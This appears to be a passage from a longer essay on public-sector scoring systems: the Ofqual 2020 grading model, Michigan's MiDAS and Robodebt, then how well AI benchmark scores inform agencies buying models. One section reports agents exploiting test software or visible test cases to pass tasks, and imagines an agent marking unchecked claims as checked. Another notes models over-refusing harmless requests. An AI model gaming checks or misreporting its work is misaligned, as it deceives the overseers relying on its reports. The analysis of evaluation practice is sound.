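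Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. The grades were generous, and if Ofqual had accepted them, 37.7% of A-level results would have been an A or the top grade, A*, up from 25.2% in 2019. Ofqual thought this would be unfair to other year groups and to pupils whose teachers had been cautious. Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual kept the rankings and used a statistical model to decide how many of each grade a school would get.

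#### Eleven models

Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 models by having each one predict the 2019 grades from earlier data. Their main measure was the share of pupils whose predicted grade exactly matched the real one. Some models used regression to predict marks or grades from pupils' earlier exam results. Others started from the school's recent grades and adjusted them if that year's pupils had a stronger or weaker record.

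Ofqual chose one of the models that started from the school's own grades. The model was among the most accurate on nearly every comparison, including those by class size and by schools' past results. It was also the easiest for the exam boards to run, and they had up to 157 qualifications to grade at once.

These tests probably made the model look better than it was, because they ranked pupils by their actual exam marks in 2019, whereas teachers ranked the pupils in 2020.

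Exact matching also treats a grade that is too low and one that is too high as equally wrong, but Ofqual wrote that giving many students too low a grade would have "far more significant consequences", because the grades were meant to let them move on to the next stage of their lives. Ofqual gave pupils the benefit of the doubt in several other decisions, but not in the measure it used to compare the models.

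#### How one pupil got a C

For each grade $k$, the model predicted the share of a school's pupils who would get that grade or better:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$

Here $c_k$ is the share who did so over the previous three years. The model used national data to predict $p_k$, the share of those past pupils who should have done so given their results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. $q_k$ is the same prediction for this year's pupils. $r$ is the share of pupils with GCSE results on record, so the adjustment counts for less if many have none.

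Ofqual's worked example is a class of 35. In the previous three years, 42.7% of the school's pupils in the subject had got a B or better. The national data predicted 38.3% for those pupils and 43.7% for the new ones, who had done slightly better at GCSE. With $r = 0.89$,

$$P_B = 42.7\% + 0.89 \times (43.7\% - 38.3\%) \approx 47.5\%.$$

Suppose the teachers expected the pupil they ranked 18th to get a B. The model places the pupil ranked $\rho$ at $(\rho - 0.5)/35$ of the way down the class. The 17th pupil, at 47.1%, is just inside the limit and gets a B, while the 18th, at 50%, gets a C.

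The model turned each pupil's position into a notional mark, with the boundary for a B at 400. The 17th pupil had about 401 marks and the 18th about 392. The exam boards then moved the boundaries so that national results came out as predicted. The 18th pupil could still get her B, but only if the national boundary fell by about eight marks.

Good coursework or a strong mock exam could help a pupil only by raising her rank, which would lower someone else's. The model predicted that 96.9% of the class would pass. The pupil ranked last was 98.6% of the way down the ranking, below that cutoff, and so failed.

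A brilliant pupil at a school with weak past results could do even worse. Suppose nobody at the school has got an A* in three years, and a class of 20 has the same GCSE record as earlier classes, except that one pupil from the top tenth nationally has replaced one from the fourth tenth. In Ofqual's example data, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, against 1.1% in the fourth, so the change raises the class's predicted share of A* grades from zero to 1.75%. The top pupil in a class of 20 is placed at 2.5%, outside the predicted 1.75%, so she gets an A at best unless the national adjustment raises her grade.

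#### Small classes

Statistics are unreliable for small groups, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades when a school had few pupils in a subject. It measured size by a kind of average of this year's number and the total in the past data:

$$\bar{n} = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{now}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}.$$

If $\bar{n}$ was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model set the grades, and between those limits pupils got a blend of the two. A class of 8 with 24 past pupils had $\bar{n} = 12$, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 30%.

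Pupils in small classes tended to benefit because teachers had been generous. About 72% of the schools entering pupils for Latin counted as small, compared with 9% in mathematics. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain a good part of that difference. At C or above, however, comprehensives gained slightly more than private schools.

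Ofqual decided not to offset this generosity by marking down pupils in larger classes. Those pupils were therefore no worse off than in a normal year, but they competed for university places with pupils who had been graded generously.

#### Accurate for the country

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, about 281,000, and raised just over 2%. It lowered about 25,000 by two grades or more. Some of these changes must have corrected grades that were too high. Nobody knows what each pupil would have got in an exam, so nobody can count the pupils whom the model graded wrongly.

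National figures could not reveal errors in individual pupils' grades. If two pupils get each other's grades, the national distribution stays the same. Ofqual found no evidence of bias against any social group, but that finding was also about averages. In its tests, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. A pupil who should have received three As but was given two As and a B would be within one grade in every subject, yet could lose a university place that required three As.

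Ofqual defended its 2020 grading model in advance by pointing out that examiners also disagree and that the model was about as accurate as ordinary marking. But pupils who disputed their grades could not ask for an exam paper to be marked again, as they could in a normal year, because the exams had been cancelled.

The regulators in all four parts of the UK used statistical models that summer, which the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. It found that the regulators had checked their results mostly in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades, and had expected appeals to deal with any problems. In its view, public concern about grades far from the teacher's prediction was predictable. Outsiders had little chance to warn Ofqual, which had told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020)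 that it would publish the precise details of its model only on results days.

A-level pupils got their results on 13 August. The government gave way after four days of protest, and *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The share of A and A* grades therefore ended up at 37.7% or more, the outcome the model was meant to prevent.

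Much of the harm in this case came directly from the number. The records were good enough for the purpose, and the model worked as Ofqual intended. A better appeals process could have helped some pupils, but officials would have had no exam scripts, and every extra B would have moved the results further from those of earlier years. The accuracy measure favoured a model that tied pupils to their school's past results, while the limit on national results left little room to give pupils the benefit of the doubt.

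Any method would have misgraded somebody, though. Using teachers' grades meant that pupils with cautious teachers lost out to pupils with generous ones.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who had committed fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire if the two didn't match. Claimants who didn't reply in time could be found guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. MiDAS ran without human checks until August 2015, and Government Technology reports that it also reviewed claims from as early as 2007.

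State law set penalties of 400%, so a person whom MiDAS wrongly accused of taking $1,000 too much could owe $5,000. The state collected some of this money by taking people's wages and tax refunds. According to the Associated Press (2017), the head of the agency's parent body said the agency could not lower the penalties on its own.

#### How often MiDAS was wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) counts 53,633 fraud findings over the period. The state later reviewed its cases in stages, so the rows below include some of the same cases.

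| Cases reviewed | Number | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Some staff involvement, partial results (May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| All cases in which nobody had appealed (August 2017) | 62,784 | about 44,000 (70%) |

The error rate that people usually quote comes from the first row, which is taken from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The rate for the whole review was lower but still very high. According to WKAR (2017), the state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

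Staff involvement roughly halved the error rate, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was still wrong in nearly half of the cases involving staff. One reason, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), is that it had averaged a worker's quarterly wages in 72% of the reversals in that group. An employee who trusts that average will make the same mistake as a computer, because someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost the job will seem to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks on benefit.

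Appeals did little to expose the problem. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted 4,955 cases resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total. Even if every appeal had succeeded, a manager who judged MiDAS by its record on appeal would have thought it was right about 93% of the time. But Sander Levin, a congressman from Michigan, said in WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* that many people never learned they had been accused. In May 2016, Michigan Public (2016) reported his complaint that the agency was still breaking federal rules on notice and due process.

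#### Was money the aim?

The agency's income from penalties rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, according to press reports. The money went into a fund that the agency controlled, and in 2016 state legislators voted to use $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

If MiDAS was scored on penalty income, it did very well. An uncontested false accusation brings in as much money as a true one and costs less than a careful investigation. This gave the state a reason not to check accusations closely.

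But revenue would have grown the same way if the agency had only wanted to handle cases with fewer staff. The law set the high penalties, and in 2017 the head of the agency's parent body planned to talk to legislators about more reasonable ones. The growth in revenue shows that the agency had an incentive, but not that anyone designed or ran MiDAS to meet a revenue target. The revenue seems to have been a by-product that made the errors easier to tolerate.

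Little of the harm came directly from pursuing a number. Most of the false findings would have been avoided if the agency had used correct weekly wages, given proper notice and had someone check each case, even if it still wanted the money. The agency may have omitted these safeguards because it wanted the money, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

In February 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to make permanent the changes it had introduced since 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Compensation took longer, and InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reported that Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants, worried that people whose cases went back a decade might have no remedy. In 2022 the Michigan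 Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no machine learning. The calculation at its centre was a division by 26.

Australians on unemployment and student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office records their earnings for the year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two and asked people to explain any difference. If they couldn't produce payslips, sometimes for jobs they had left years before, the department could bill them for a debt based on their average fortnightly income.

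Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and people lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$100. These rules are simplified, but the real ones work in a similar way. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would be entitled to only A$50, so the scheme calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when in fact she owes nothing.

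Averaging income gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, but most people who claim benefits for part of a year have incomes that vary.

#### The saving

The government's target was a budget saving. Its 2015 budget counted on A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures against welfare overpayment, with this scheme as a main part, and it raised its expectations in later years. Officials proposed the scheme and supplied the estimates, and ministers adopted them. The estimates did not include the time people would spend looking for old payslips or how a false debt would affect them.

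The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow officials to raise debts in this way. The commission found that the proposal went to Cabinet without that warning. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts.

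In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, which the government had demanded from some 433,000 people. The government had to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected, and it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after lawyers used the commission's evidence to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

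Robodebt saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, according to the commission's figures, so it failed even as a way to save money. It would have been just as unlawful if it had met every savings forecast.

#### Why the department used averages

The department would have avoided most of the harm if it had used people's real fortnightly earnings, as the law required. Some harm would have remained, since a sudden demand can also distress someone who owes a genuine debt because of an honest mistake.

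The savings target nevertheless had a large indirect effect. Before the scheme, staff could ask employers for payroll records, which was slow, and they checked about 20,000 cases a year. At the scheme's height, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week. Its existing staff could not have looked up each person's earnings at that speed, and hiring more would have used up much of the saving.

Some people won their appeals, but an appeal can correct one person's debt without correcting the method used to calculate it. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in court, where a public judgment might have ended the scheme, and it kept sending debts to other people.

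The commission put much of the blame on ministers and senior officials who failed to ask about the law or kept quiet about it. A savings target alone can't explain what happened, because governments set them every year and very few lead to hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

### How far three scandals support the fifth premise

The evidence from schools limits the fifth premise to cases in which a score competes with an omitted goal that nothing protects. In England, the competition was unusually direct because one pupil's B could be another's C. But the damage didn't require anyone to cheat or neglect their work. The grading formula prioritized stable national results over doubts about individual pupils, so the case supports the premises about exchange rates at least as much as the premise about damage.

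Robodebt fits the fifth premise better. Checking people's real earnings competed with saving money for the same staff time. The law and the tribunal should have protected claimants, but the department could ignore both, so they gave little protection. Michigan is the weakest support because it isn't clear that anyone was pursuing the number.

This section includes all three cases because they went wrong. Governments don't hold Royal Commissions into systems that work, so a list of scandals cannot be used to estimate how often targets do harm. If 5 in every 100 systems caused serious harm whether or not they had a single target, there would be no reason to blame the targets.

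To find out, researchers would need to list every system that a group of agencies introduced over some period, including quiet successes and near misses such as Amsterdam's fraud model, which the city shelved after a pilot. For each system, they would measure the target and at least one goal it left out, using records that the agency's staff had no reason to distort. They would also need to compare the results with those of similar offices that had no target or adopted the system later.

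Getting the second measurement would be the hardest part, because agencies seldom record what their targets leave out. Michigan learned how often MiDAS was wrong only when its staff reopened the cases.

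## What benchmark scores of AI models say about public use

An agency that buys an AI model today can look up dozens of scores for free before the model can harm anyone. Michigan had nothing like them for MiDAS. Suppose the benefits agency wants a *language model*, software trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write, to read claimants' letters and draft decisions. The vendor's brochure lists scores of 90% on a reasoning test and 97% on a bias test, and second place in a public ranking. How useful these results are to the agency depends on how closely the tests resemble its work, and few of them involve anything like a benefit claim.

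### Tests of government work

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) set out what a benchmark would need before its scores could guide a public agency. They looked at tests of *agents*, language models that can take a series of actions, such as searching files or filling in forms, with little supervision. Drawing on public administration research, they ask for realistic tasks and data, tasks that link together into a process, and work that public bodies do. They want the results to include cost and fairness as well as a success rate.

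Linked tasks matter because mistakes accumulate. If a claim takes five steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole claim right only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. Rystrøm and colleagues add that failures such as MiDAS are often attributed to too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps around it. A test that covered only the decision about whether a claimant had committed fraud would have missed the averaged wages that went into MiDAS and the questionnaires that people never answered.

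The researchers searched a preprint server and several machine learning conferences for papers about benchmarks for agents, and found about 1,300. They had an open language model label the papers against each criterion. To check its labels, they labelled 54 of the papers by hand, with two people reading each, and refined the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs well enough.

No benchmark met all the criteria. Of the papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and 77.6% reported neither. Eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in court administration, climate finance, logistics and security, but none covered work similar to that of an agency that pays benefits.

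The labels were less reliable for some criteria than for others. On whether a benchmark tested a process, the model's labels matched those of human readers only weakly, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two people reading the same paper was only 0.48 on whether it reported fairness. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that these errors don't threaten their conclusion, because the model was generally more likely than people to label a paper as meeting a criterion. That is true of process and realism, but the model labeled only 15.2% of the papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with 23.5% for people, so there may be more than eight such benchmarks.

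The main result is more reliable. Only one paper of any kind reported both cost and fairness, so the model could have missed a complete benchmark only by misreading that paper or by overlooking cost or fairness figures in another. However, the search would not have found tests that agencies or vendors keep private. The researchers also checked only whether a paper reported some measure of fairness, not whether the measure was suitable, and Amsterdam's four measures gave conflicting results for one model.

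Rystrøm and colleagues don't dismiss general tests. An agency can learn something from a test of whether a model follows a required document format, even if no public body wrote the test.

### Whether a score matches its name

A general test of reasoning or bias would be more useful to the agency if it had construct validity, meaning that it really measured reasoning or bias. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Several members of the team later screened the agent benchmarks.

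Most benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Such checks matter when scores are close. If a model gets 80% on a test of 500 questions, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a vendor's two-point lead may be due to chance.

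A test may be good even if the paper describing it gives no evidence of validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for that evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order, and should agree more than tests that measure different things. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured, set aside eight whose scores varied too little or whose rankings were unreliable, and compared the rest.

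The safety tests often failed the first check. Two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. An agency looking for the least biased model could therefore choose a different one depending on which bias test it used. The tests may be badly made, or "bias" may cover several different things, and the method can't show which explanation is right. In either case, the agency can't treat a score from one bias test as a measure of bias in general.

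In BBQ, a test for bias, a model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. This should worry buyers, because a score of 97% in a vendor's brochure could mean mainly that the model is good at logic puzzles.

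The way a test is marked also affected the rankings. Many newer benchmarks use another language model to judge the answers. Whether two tests shared this method was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked the models than whether they shared a subject.

#### One refusal score, several behaviours

Even a single test can measure several different things. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, averages results from five benchmarks into one safety score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether its questions about harmful requests measure one trait, a model's tendency to refuse them. Three of the four relevant datasets barely distinguished the models, because nearly every model passed nearly every question. That left HarmBench, on which the models passed 67% of the time.

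If HarmBench measures one trait, a single number for each model should be enough to predict which of the 398 questions it will pass. The researchers fitted a formula of this kind to part of the results from 81 models and tested it on the rest. They then tried a formula with three numbers per model, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best one-number formula typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72%, and the three-number formula about 77%.

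The copyright questions explain much of this. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with refusing to help someone make a weapon. Without those questions, a second number still improved the predictions, but only from about 75% to 76%. So HarmBench's score clearly mixes refusal with memory, but there is weaker evidence that refusal itself consists of several traits.

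The mixing also affected comparisons between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, the researchers found 13 questions on which the two companies' models still differed. When they matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one such question remained. They caution that this matching could also hide real differences. The results concern one set of models, and two language models graded the responses.

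### How ten tasks decided a ranking

Two agencies can agree on the tasks and on how well each system did them, and still disagree about which system won. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied tests in which agents rewrite parts of real programs to make them run faster. One of them, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks. On each task $i$ it divides the agent's speed-up by that of an expert's solution to get a ratio $r_i$, and then combines the ratios as

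$$\text{score} = \frac{498}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\ 0.001)}.$$

The score is a harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down sharply. A task adds 1 to the sum in the formula's denominator if the agent matches the expert, but can add 1,000 if the agent fails badly.

An agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks and fails completely on the last would score $498/(497+1000) \approx 0.33$. A second agent that achieves half the expert's speed-up on every task would score higher, at 0.5. Counting the tasks on which each agent matches the expert, as a similar benchmark called GSO does, would reverse the ranking, giving the first agent 497 and the second 0.

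In the real results, the ten worst tasks were only 2% of all tasks but made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of each agent's sum. A single task made up a third of the sum for the top-ranked agent. Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a cap, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum.

| Model behind the agent | Rank on GSO | Rank on SWE-fficiency | Rank on SWE-fficiency with the cap |
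|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The cap changed six of the eight ranks. The two official rankings differ on which agent is better in 9 of the 28 pairs, but with the cap they would differ in only 3. Developers have since released stronger models, but the same arithmetic would apply to them.

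None of this makes the original rule wrong. Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalise severe failures, and a benefits agency might want that, since one family left without money for months can matter more than small delays for hundreds. But the size of the penalty determines how much ordinary performance is worth giving up to avoid a disaster. SWE-fficiency's penalty was set for software engineering, and an agency that chooses a model by its rank on the benchmark adopts the same trade-off.

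### When 97% is not enough

An average also doesn't show how a system's mistakes are spread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%.

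Repetition alone would explain much of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The single-try score is accurate, but a person who deals with an agency four times a year needs the score for four tries. Neither score gives an error rate for office work, because the designers picked questions on which a failure would be surprising. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model should be tested on scanned payslips before anyone relies on it to read them.

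A test of consistency can also mislead, because it can favour a system whose errors always fall on the same people. Suppose one system has a 3% chance of misreading any letter, while another reads typed letters perfectly but misreads all handwritten ones, which make up 3% of the post. Both are 97% accurate. The first reads all four letters from the same claimant correctly about 89% of the time. The second does so for 97% of claimants, if each claimant either always types or always writes by hand, so it looks more consistent. But a claimant who can't type will never get a correct answer from it.

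An overall score can hide poor performance in one language. If 95% of test letters are in English and 5% are in Welsh, a system that reads 99% of the English letters correctly and 59% of the Welsh ones still scores 97%. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite experiments in which averaging hid weaknesses in subtopics with few questions. They expect the same problem where a test has few examples from some groups of people. An overall score can't rule this out, and hardly any of the agent benchmarks report results by group.

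### Passing without doing the work

Tying rewards to test scores led some Chicago teachers to change their pupils' answers, and AI developers also have much to gain or lose from their scores. Branford and Kraft recount that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. They also criticise OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and keeping this secret until it announced a model that did well on it. The funding is not evidence that OpenAI cheated, but buyers could reasonably have wanted to know about it.

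AI agents can also cheat without being asked to. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by the research organisation METR on leading models that exploited the testing software, or test cases they could see, instead of completing the task. For instance, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. METR's examples show that this happens, but they don't measure how often.

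A benefits agency would still face this danger after the purchase. If managers judge an AI agent by how many claims it marks as checked, it can do well by marking claims it has not checked. A caseworker could do the same, but would risk being caught by a colleague and losing the job. An agent might do it across every office before anyone compared its records with the claims.

### Rankings and levels

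Shared benchmarks have served AI research well. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the field's dependence on benchmarks but call them an "unusually effective" choice, because they let laboratories compare methods directly and funders see progress. Without them, researchers would have had to rely much more on reputation and demonstrations that a developer could stage.

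The best evidence for trusting benchmarks comes from a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new set of photographs to match ImageNet. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* reports that the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed. If developers had merely tuned their models to the old photographs, the leading models should have fallen in the ranking.

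Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can be a good guide for research without guaranteeing how well a model will perform in use. A research team that trusts a misleading benchmark wastes some of its own time and money, but when an agency trusts an accuracy figure that is too optimistic, other people suffer the consequences. A model advertised as 95% accurate could be the best on the market and still be only 83% accurate on the agency's claims, in which case it would get 1,700 of every 10,000 claims wrong instead of 500.

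A ranking can help agencies compare vendors, but Koyejo points out that the ImageNet result covers only one kind of change, a new and harder sample of the same task. Rankings can become unreliable when some developers train for a test more than others do, or when the leading models all score about the same. The second problem is common. Ulurmak and Kurban report that in a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 had high or very high *saturation*, meaning they could no longer separate the best models well. An agency's shortlist would probably consist of those models.

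Governments are also starting to use benchmarks as certificates. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's own research centre, explains that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in setting accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". The paper reviews about 110 critical publications and urges policy-makers to treat benchmarks with caution and to examine the tests as closely as the models. A company might follow that advice by trying a model out first, but a regulator can't easily do so because it often has to decide before the public is exposed to any risk.

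### Do all the scores rise together?

The strongest argument for a single score is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If one underlying ability explains most of the differences between models, a composite score loses little information, and the choice of weights hardly matters.

Desai and colleagues provide good recent evidence for this defence, although they were looking for faults in benchmarks. They took pairs of tests and tried to predict which questions each model would get right, first assuming that the model had one ability across both tests and then that it had a separate ability for each. They measured the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table gives the average gain from using two abilities instead of one.

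| Pair of tests | Gain from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both on refusing harmful requests | 0.021 |
| Both on *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests | 0.010 |
| One on refusing harmful requests, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities improved the predictions by about one percentage point, less than treating two reasoning tests as separate did. The overall pattern also held within each group when models from before and after October 2024 were analysed separately. The defence is therefore largely right about general ability. An agency that wants a model to summarise long documents should test that task directly, because summarisation was the one ability that was distinct from the others, but it need not worry much about how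 to weight reasoning against knowledge.

The agreement is probably weaker among the models an agency would consider. The 53 models ranged from very small ones to some of the largest available, and a large model usually beats a tiny one at almost everything. Similarly, Human Development Index rankings were stable across all countries, but among the top ten they depended heavily on the weights.

The last row of the table is a clear exception to the common factor. Models that are better at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Both matter to a benefits office, because claimants write to it about violence at home, drug use and thoughts of suicide, and an overcautious model might refuse to process their letters. Combining the two into one safety score would require deciding how much weight to give each, just as building a fraud model requires weighing missed cases against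 false alarms.

General capability scores also don't measure equal treatment. A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes, which helps everyone, but two equally capable models can make their mistakes about different people. BBQ, a bias benchmark, makes this harder to notice because a model's score can rise when its reasoning improves, even if its treatment of men and women hasn't changed.

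Lotfi and colleagues give a deeper reason for doubting that success on earlier benchmarks will carry over. Whether a system is safe or governable depends on standards that people have to work out together, while whether a photograph contains a dog doesn't depend on who marks the test. Nobody has shown that scores track progress on safety or governability as well as they did on recognising dogs. This contrast is too sharp in places, since an agency can check objectively whether a letter states the deadline for an appeal. But the agency still has to decide how long the deadline should be and what counts as an adequate reason.

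No test of a model can measure much about due process, because due process depends on what the agency does. A more capable system than MiDAS might have detected that an average of quarterly wages was a poor guide to what someone earned in a given week. But the agency would still have had to make sure people knew about the accusation and give them a fair chance to answer it.

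## Ways to judge a public system without a single score

A benefits agency can make fair notice, appeals, and other legal rights conditions of using any system, however accurate, instead of averaging them with everything else. It can also publish more of its results, let other people set the weights, run a trial, or decide not to predict what individuals will do.

### Minimum requirements first

Suppose four vendors each offer the benefits agency a system for finding serious errors, and the agency tests all four systems on 10,000 claims, of which 300 contain an error. Of the 9,700 people whose claims are correct, 9,200 write to the agency in English and 500 in Welsh.

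| | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Vendor 3 | Vendor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 220 | 210 | 190 | 170 |
| People wrongly flagged | 380 | 390 | 410 | 210 |
| Share of correct English claims flagged | 3.9% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Share of correct Welsh claims flagged | 4.0% | 12.0% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Gives a reason for each flag | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agency requires a reason for every flag, and it allows a system to flag no more than 5% of the correct claims in either language. Vendor 1 fails because it gives no reasons, and Vendor 2 fails because it flags more than 5% of the correct claims in Welsh. If the agency then ranks the other two by errors found, Vendor 3 wins.

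Vendor 1 can't make up for the missing reasons by finding more errors, as it could have in a weighted average. This suits legal rights, because if the law entitles a claimant to a reason, the agency owes her one no matter how much it would save by not giving it.

The requirements have a drawback, though. Vendor 3 finds 20 fewer errors than Vendor 2 and wrongly flags 20 more people. It wrongly flags 38 fewer Welsh speakers but 58 more English speakers. Someone who thinks every false flag is equally bad will see the 5% limit as a mistake. A defender of the limit can reply that people shouldn't face three times the risk of a false flag because of the language they write in.

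A system also gets no credit for doing better than a limit requires. Vendor 4 wrongly flags about half as many people as Vendor 3, but that makes no difference once both have passed. An error rate is also a poor way to express some rights. If every claimant is entitled to notice, an agency that notifies 99% of them has not complied, so it also needs a way to find the other 1% and correct the failure.

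An agency can apply some requirements before anyone builds a model. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about whether the prediction task is legitimate and the data suitable. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists 27 questions and argues for stopping any project whose developers can't answer them satisfactorily. An agency keen on a system may be too easily satisfied, so somebody else should judge the answers.

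### Results by group and by case

Vendor 2 looks slightly better than Vendor 3 if judged only on the total number of people wrongly flagged. The agency discovered the problem because it thought to compare languages. If it let outsiders examine the result for each claim, they could compare groups the agency hadn't thought of.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing AI benchmark results question by question. Every test run produces a record of each question, the model's answer and the mark it received, but developers often discard these records once they have an average. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. In one of its examples, newer models scored well on a test meant to be harder than an earlier one, but the averages can't show whether the models had become more able or had already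 seen the questions in training.

A benefits agency can't put its claim records online, because the details of a case may identify a family even without a name. It could give auditors secure access instead. It would also have to keep some test cases secret, or vendors could train their systems on them.

Breaking results down by group creates a statistical problem too. If an agency checks 20 groups, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem to be treated badly when none is. Small groups also provide little evidence, because showing that a mistake is rare in each group requires enough cases from that group.

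### Letting other people set the weights

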